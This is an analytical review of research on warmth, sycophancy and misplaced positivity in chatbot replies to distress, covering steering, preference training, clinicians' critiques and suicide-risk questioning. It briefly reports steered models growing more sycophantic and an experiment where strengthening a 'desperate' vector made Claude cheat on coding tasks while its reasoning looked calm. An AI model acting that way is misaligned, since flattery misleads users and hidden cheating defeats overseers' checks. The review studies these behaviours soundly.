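Steering involves no new training data, which gives it one clear advantage over training as evidence about warmth. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) finds that much of the damage from training on warm replies comes from the unfamiliar training data, not the warm rewriting. That weakens the case against warmth in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, although their models trained on cold versions of the same conversations mostly avoided the damage. Unfamiliar training data can't explain why Qwen and Gemma became more sycophantic when steered.

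But steering is much cruder than training. It adds the same emotion whether the user is grieving or asking for approval of a loan, while preference training can reward sympathy in the first case and a frank warning in the second. The trade-off in Claude may therefore show only what happens when a developer turns all positive emotion up or down, not that a trained model must choose between sycophancy and harshness. A steering experiment also does not prove that a model's ordinary sycophancy comes from the same direction.

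Preference methods can only choose among the replies someone has collected. *You Can't Prefer Emotions You Don't Sample* (2026) found that models trained with DPO express emotions less intensely than requested, mainly because strong examples are rare among the replies the model generates for training. A larger and more varied set of candidate replies made the models about 54% more responsive to requests for a particular valence. Steering might help produce more varied candidates, such as warm replies that disagree with the user.

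Like Soligo and colleagues, Anthropic worries that training might only hide a model's internal state, although DPO seems to have weakened that state in Gemma. In one of Anthropic's experiments, strengthening the "desperate" vector made Claude cheat more on programming tasks, sometimes while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical. The negative-emotion penalty acts only on word probabilities, so it could make "pathetic" rarer without changing the internal activity behind a contemptuous reply. A developer could check for this by measuring how strongly the "hostile" and "loving" vectors activate on the same messages before and after training with the penalty.

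## How readers, clinicians and ethicists judge softened replies

Measurements inside a model can show that its tone has changed, but not whether the new tone comforts anyone. People who judge softened replies to someone in distress often complain that the reply ignores the person's pain or plays it down. Almajed and ALdayel (2025) named this fault in *Incongruent Positivity*. The term refers to cheerful or reassuring replies that dismiss, minimise or unrealistically brighten what the user is going through.

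### Misplaced cheer in replies to grief and worry

Almajed and ALdayel collected 745 posts from Reddit. They classed the 379 posts from forums on grief and stress as severe and the 366 from forums on relationships and general advice as mild. They took the highest-ranked human reply to each post and had Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model from Meta, write another. Two trained raters then labelled both replies without knowing which was human. The table lists the labels with the paper's paraphrased examples.

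| Label | User's situation | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissive | overwhelmed by homework | "Stop overthinking, try taking a deep breath and move on." |
| Minimising | burned out at school | "Everyone goes through this. Try drinking more water and walking daily." |
| Unrealistic | failed a test three times | "everything will magically work out!" |
| None of these | stressed about a job interview | "That sounds tough. Interviews can be overwhelming." |

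A penalty on negative words would probably discourage "tough" and "overwhelming" in the good reply, but do little to discourage "Everyone goes through this", which has no plainly negative words.

For the severe posts, Almajed and ALdayel report these shares:

| Label | Human replies | Model replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 20.0% |
| Minimising | 26.8% | 33.0% |
| Dismissive | 7.0% | 15.4% |
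| Unrealistic | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The table's figures are inconsistent, which casts doubt on the large gap in the first row. If 20.0% of the model's replies were free of misplaced positivity, the other 80% should each have at least one of the three faults, but the shares for those faults add up to only 48.9%. In the human column, "none" and "minimising" add up to more than 100%, although no reply should have both labels.

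The comparison of dismissive replies is more reliable. About 58 model replies and 27 human ones out of 379 were dismissive, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. However, the raters often disagreed about severe posts. Their agreement on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.31 for severe posts and 0.88 for mild ones. The human replies were also the ones Reddit users had ranked highest, so they were probably better than typical replies. The study is fair evidence that a small model's replies dismiss grief more often than well-liked human replies do, but it doesn't show how large the difference is.

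The raters also chose which reply gave more emotional relief. They preferred the model's reply 65.8% of the time for mild posts, but for severe posts they preferred the human reply 50.1% of the time and found no relief in either 21.3% of the time. So general reassurance may be good enough for a minor worry but fail someone who is bereaved. The negative-emotion penalty can't account for this difference, because its classifier estimates how likely a message is to be negative, not how serious the trouble is.

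Training on more emotional examples didn't prevent misplaced positivity. Almajed and ALdayel fine-tuned two larger models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, on replies from online peer supporters. They used two sets of 1,047 replies, one with moderate or strong emotional reactions and the other with little or none. After training on the strong reactions, 53.4% of the 3-billion-parameter model's replies to severe posts were minimising, as were 62.1% of the 7-billion-parameter model's replies to mild posts. After training on the weak reactions, more than half of the replies in both cases had no misplaced positivity. They suspect that the emotional examples taught the models to give generic reassurance. This result is tentative because the labels came from a classifier that scored only 0.52 on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect.

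Preference training is a more direct remedy, since a reply with misplaced cheer can be used as the worse reply in a training pair. Chandra, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Aligning with Lived Experience*, using 4,455 posts from mental health forums on Reddit. For each post, GPT-4.1 combined the comments into a preferred reply and wrote a rejected one based on a list of 11 bad ways to give support, including misguided positivity and emotional invalidation. Three small models first learned to predict the preferred replies, then learned through DPO to favour them over the rejected ones.

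The second step added almost nothing to the main measure, the share of a model's recommendations that matched those of Reddit commenters. For one model, that share rose from 30% to 47% after the first step and to 48% after the second. Chandra and colleagues didn't count misguidedly positive replies, so the rejected examples may have reduced them without this showing in the results. The training also moved the models away from emotional support and towards practical advice, which may not be what a grieving person wants.

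### Larger models, and what readers miss

Llama 3.2 1B is far weaker than the chatbots most people use, and no comparable count of misplaced positivity seems to exist for a large current model. The closest test is in *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026), which had GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, answer 2,991 Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice. The model answered each post once without special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist.

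Two other models checked the replies for nine behaviours in three groups. Soothing includes telling users that their feelings are understandable. Reframing offers another way to see the situation. Endorsing means agreeing with the user's account of what caused the problem or who is to blame.

Each of the three soothing behaviours appeared in at least 80% of replies, so GPT-5.6 usually acknowledges distress. That's reassuring, but a reply can acknowledge a feeling and then minimise it in the next sentence, and the nine behaviours did not include misplaced cheer. The next table shows how the instructions changed the replies, in standard deviations from the version without instructions.

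| Instruction | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| reply as a friend | +0.35 | −0.08 | +0.21 |
| reply as a therapist | +0.48 | +0.22 | −0.10 |

The therapist instruction made the model more comforting and slightly less likely to agree. Developers may therefore be able to reduce agreement without the harshness that appeared when researchers used steering to suppress warmth.

Ordinary readers hardly noticed these differences. Chi and colleagues asked 94 American adults to rate replies for helpfulness from 0 to 4, and the averages did not clearly differ: 2.73 without instructions, 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist. The readers also checked the replies for the nine behaviours, and by majority vote found only 18 of the 30 instances of endorsing that two clinically trained raters had both identified. The trained raters themselves agreed only moderately about endorsing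 (kappa 0.40), so the true number of misses is uncertain. Still, crowd ratings like those in the penalty's original test are weak evidence that a reply is good for the user.

*AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) reports a similar result for somewhat older large models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B. 500 people rated 593 replies by humans and models, and they liked the models' replies even though these followed a template.

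A test that doesn't depend on whether readers like a reply would be more informative. *MHSafeEval* (2026) presents one for AI counsellors that treats emotional dismissal as a separate harm from toxic language. For each harm, it distinguishes whether the chatbot commits it, introduces it, reinforces what the user started or lets it continue. A chatbot that tells an unhappy worker "You are useless" commits the harm, while one that encourages a user's existing hostility reinforces it, which is close to echoing. A developer could use such a test to check whether a penalty on negative words had merely replaced insults with dismissal.

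### What therapists praise and what they object to

Therapists' comments show more precisely how a kind-sounding reply can fail. In *Evaluating an LLM-Powered Chatbot for Cognitive Restructuring* (2025), Wang, Wang and colleagues, a different group from the one that proposed the penalty, instructed GPT-4 to guide people through cognitive restructuring. This technique involves examining distressing thoughts and finding more accurate ones. Nineteen young adults held 95 conversations with the chatbot, and four mental health professionals read the logs.

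All four reviewers praised the chatbot for validating users' feelings, but several warned of "toxic positivity", meaning optimism so insistent that it dismisses real distress. When one user gave hardly any evidence against a negative thought, the chatbot replied "That's a great example!" One reviewer felt that the upbeat tone almost invalidated a user who had been treated badly, since it didn't change how other people had behaved. The chatbot seemed to praise users most when they wrote least, which made the praise sound fake.

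Some of the objections were to vagueness rather than cheerfulness. When a user felt "embarrassed", the chatbot called the experience "tough". One reviewer objected that embarrassment is a specific feeling and that "tough" steered the user away from it. "Tough" also appears in Almajed and ALdayel's example of a good reply, so whether it works depends on what the user has said. A penalty on negative words would encourage such substitutions whenever the vaguer word scored better.

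The chatbot also challenged anger that a reviewer considered healthy. Anger at mistreatment can help someone set boundaries, and a therapist may want to explore it before trying to change it. The researchers suggest that the chatbot made this mistake because they designed it to find and correct negative thoughts. This design also limits what the study shows about chatbots without that task. The researchers also excluded people with severe symptoms, so the reviewers saw few conversations where misplaced cheer would matter most.

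In *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* (Scholich, Barr and colleagues, 2025), seventeen licensed therapists and seven chatbots from May 2024 answered the same scripted messages. One script was about a family conflict over a relationship, and the other was about depression and social anxiety that led to suicidal thoughts. The table gives averages per therapist or chatbot.

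| | Therapists | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Words written | 393 | 1,415 |
| Requests for more detail | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Suggestions | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| Reassurance | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Affirmation | 0.8 | 2.3 |

The chatbots reassured and affirmed more than the therapists, but they also wrote 3.6 times as much. Per 1,000 words, they reassured about twice as often (1.1 times compared with 0.5) and affirmed slightly less often (1.6 compared with 2.0). The therapists asked for more detail about 17 times per 1,000 words, compared with about 2.4 times for the chatbots. Asking too few questions may therefore be a bigger fault than showing too much warmth, and changing the replies' emotional tone wouldn't fix it.

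One recent system takes nearly the opposite approach from the negative-emotion penalty. Sakagami, Ayedoun and Tokumaru (2026), in *Beyond Toxic Positivity*, argue that companion chatbots become more familiar and cheerful the longer they know a user, even when the user brings up something terrible. Their system accounts for the emotional weight of the topic as well as the closeness of the relationship. When the topic is heavy, it limits cheerfulness and intimacy, and uses validation and more tentative wording.

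Eighteen observers compared Sakagami and colleagues' new system with a version that considered only closeness, over a simulated eight weeks. They rated the new system as more natural, more empathetic and safer to confide in. Sakagami and colleagues call these findings exploratory, and the observers weren't in distress. But their system can react when the topic turns heavy partway through a conversation, whereas the penalty depends only on the first message.

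### Asking directly about suicide

Soft language is most dangerous when a user may be suicidal. The therapists in the study by Scholich and colleagues said they drop their usual indirect manner in a crisis. One described asking very bluntly whether the person has a plan and the means to carry it out. The chatbots were directive about the family conflict but vague about the danger. Pi, a companion chatbot, wrote "please don't do that", and Replika wrote "there are many reasons to stick around". These replies are gentle but don't help establish how much danger the person is in.

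Many people avoid asking directly about suicide because they fear planting the idea. According to *Research on the pathophysiology, treatment, and prevention of suicide*, a 2019 review, 65% of the research ethics committee members in one survey worried that suicide research might increase participants' risk. Some of the cancer-care professionals interviewed for *Practitioners' perspective* had the same fear about asking their patients.

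The 2019 review concludes that discussing suicide with patients often reduces their distress and suicidal thoughts. In one small study it cites, 17 of 20 patients with bipolar disorder said that talking about suicide hadn't distressed them. *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses*, a 2026 paper, cites meta-analyses and reviews which found that asking about suicide doesn't appear to cause suicidal thoughts. It adds that people often don't mention such thoughts unless someone asks.

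How people ask about suicide still matters. The clinical guidance in *Predicting short-term suicide risk* gives no reason to think that appropriate questions increase the risk, but it recommends exploring the subject gently and gradually and warns against a yes-or-no interrogation. A minority of the women interviewed in India for *Women's awareness of perinatal mental health conditions* found questions about suicide distressing or unacceptable. All of this evidence is about questions from people, and users might react differently to the same question from a chatbot.

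A direct question needs a word such as "suicide", "kill" or "die". "Are you feeling low?" is no substitute, because a suicidal person can truthfully say yes without revealing the danger. The negative-emotion penalty makes these words rarer, and its formula gives a rough idea of how much. Take a word with the same scores as "sadness", and let $q$ be the rate at which human supporters use it at a certain point in a reply. If the average score of the next word is neutral and the guidance term is left aside, training settles at a probability of

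$$p = \frac{q}{1 + 1.04} \approx 0.49\,q$$

A therapist assessing suicide risk would ask about suicidal thoughts, a plan and the means. If each question depends on a word that the chatbot is half as likely as a human to use, the chance that it asks all three falls to about an eighth of the human rate.

People may seldom ask about suicidal thoughts to begin with. *How do healthcare professionals interview patients to assess suicide risk?* (McCabe, Sterno and colleagues, 2017) screened 319 video-recorded visits to British outpatient mental health services and found exchanges about suicidal thoughts in only 77. Many of the other patients may have given no cause for concern, but the ordinary conversations a model learns from probably contain such questions even less often.

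Direct questions are most useful when the signs of risk are ambiguous, and chatbots have handled such cases poorly. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (2026), a review of earlier studies, found that chatbots' judgements matched clinical standards fairly well when the risk was very low or very high, but not in between. According to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026), the company Mpathic similarly found that six leading models mostly avoided dangerous answers about suicide, but had trouble when the risk was subtle or developed over a long conversation.

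Developers can use *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026), an open-source test, to check how penalising negative words affects a chatbot's safety. A model plays 100 different users, 90 of them at some risk of suicide, and a second model judges the chatbot's replies using up to 35 questions that clinicians helped to write. One part of the test covers whether the chatbot follows up signs of risk with clarifying questions. If a chatbot did worse on that part after training with the penalty, then even if its replies sounded kind, the penalty would have made it less safe.

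### The moral case against empathetic chatbots

The therapists wanted chatbots to show empathy more skilfully, but Curry and Cercas Curry (2022) argue in *Computer says "No"* that chatbots shouldn't respond to emotions with empathy at all. They say emotions are useful. Grief shows people what they valued, sometimes for the first time, and lets others see it too. Anger signals an injustice and motivates people to act. If a boss refuses someone a deserved promotion because of their gender, a colleague's anger may lead to a formal complaint. A chatbot that soothes that anger might prevent the complaint and leave the injustice in place.

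Someone who wants to calm or strengthen an emotion first has to judge whether it is appropriate. Curry and Cercas Curry list several ways an emotion can be inappropriate. It can misrepresent the situation, like fear where there is no danger, or rest on bad reasons. Showing it can be unwise, as with anger at a person with a gun. It can also be morally objectionable, like pleasure in someone else's pain. Pleasant emotions can fail in these ways too, as when an uncle is proud of his nephew's marks in mathematics but the nephew cheated.

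Whether to encourage a feeling also depends on the person. A good friend might encourage anger in someone who rarely stands up for themselves, and dampen justified pride in someone who tends to be arrogant. Curry and Cercas Curry argue that a chatbot can't make such judgements because it doesn't understand the emotion, has no sound values for deciding which feelings to validate and, unlike a friend, can't take responsibility for the result. They conclude that regulating emotions has no place in conversational AI, though they accept that validating a user's feelings may be helpful in psychotherapy and education.

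Curry and Cercas Curry warn against treating happiness as the mere absence of negative emotions, and call technology that pursues it an "emotional pacifier". Their warning is a strong objection to the goal behind the negative-emotion penalty. In the original test, a conversation succeeded only if the user ended up in a positive mood, whether or not they had good reason to be sad or angry. Even when the penalty's designers suspected abrupt cheerfulness in their 2022 ablation, they saw it mainly as a failure to cheer the user up gradually enough.

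The argument isn't an objection to preventing insults, though, because a chatbot that doesn't call a user pathetic isn't deciding what the user should feel. A penalty that removed only contempt would be compatible with what Curry and Cercas Curry say about the value of grief and anger.

Curry and Cercas Curry's case is weaker against simple acknowledgement. A reply such as "You sound furious. What happened?" neither calms the anger nor declares it justified. The ratings by Chi and colleagues suggest that a reply can comfort someone without agreeing with them, since soothing and endorsing were almost uncorrelated (0.04). Curry and Cercas Curry could answer that even acknowledgement gives a false impression of understanding, but that objection is about deception, and a developer could address at least part of it by being open about what the chatbot is.

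They also pay too little attention to the harm of an unempathetic reply. In their view, a chatbot that tries to influence an emotion and fails does nothing of ethical consequence. That's hard to accept when someone has just disclosed a death or a wish to die, because the chatbot will send some reply, and a cold one can also hurt.

### How far reported benefits answer the objection

The best reply to Curry and Cercas Curry is that chatbots seem to help some people. Chi and colleagues cite a 2017 randomised trial in which people reported fewer symptoms of depression after two weeks with Woebot, a chatbot that delivers cognitive behavioural therapy. According to the science news site Scienceline, a 2025 study in *NEJM AI* found that using a chatbot reduced symptoms of depression and generalised anxiety. Liying Wang, a researcher at Florida State University who wasn't involved in the study, told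 the site that the technology is unpredictable.

Trials are the strongest evidence here, but these two only partly answer the objection. Both concern treatment for mental health problems, and Curry and Cercas Curry already make an exception for psychotherapy. Woebot also followed a structured programme, whereas a general chatbot can say almost anything. And a trial of a whole programme can't show how much of the benefit came from empathetic wording rather than the exercises.

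Evidence about everyday use is more relevant to the objection but much weaker. *Generative Confidants* (2026) collected diaries and interviews from 24 people who used tools such as ChatGPT and Claude for emotional support. Twenty-two said they felt better during or after conversations, often calmer, relieved or heard. The study had no comparison group, and people who find such conversations useless are unlikely to keep having them. Some participants also felt relief just from typing out their feelings, which would have helped without any reply.

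Half of the participants worried that chatbots tell users what they want to hear, and some feared becoming dependent on a system that never challenged them. One participant's description of a traumatic childhood experience was flagged under OpenAI's content policy, which made the conversation awkward. Treating painful content as a violation can fail the people who most need to talk about it.

These benefits are a good reason to reject a complete ban on empathy in chatbots, especially in structured treatment, but they don't show that everyday emotional support from chatbots does more good than harm. Feeling better is also a poor test of the main objection, because users would probably also report feeling better after a chatbot had talked them out of justified anger.
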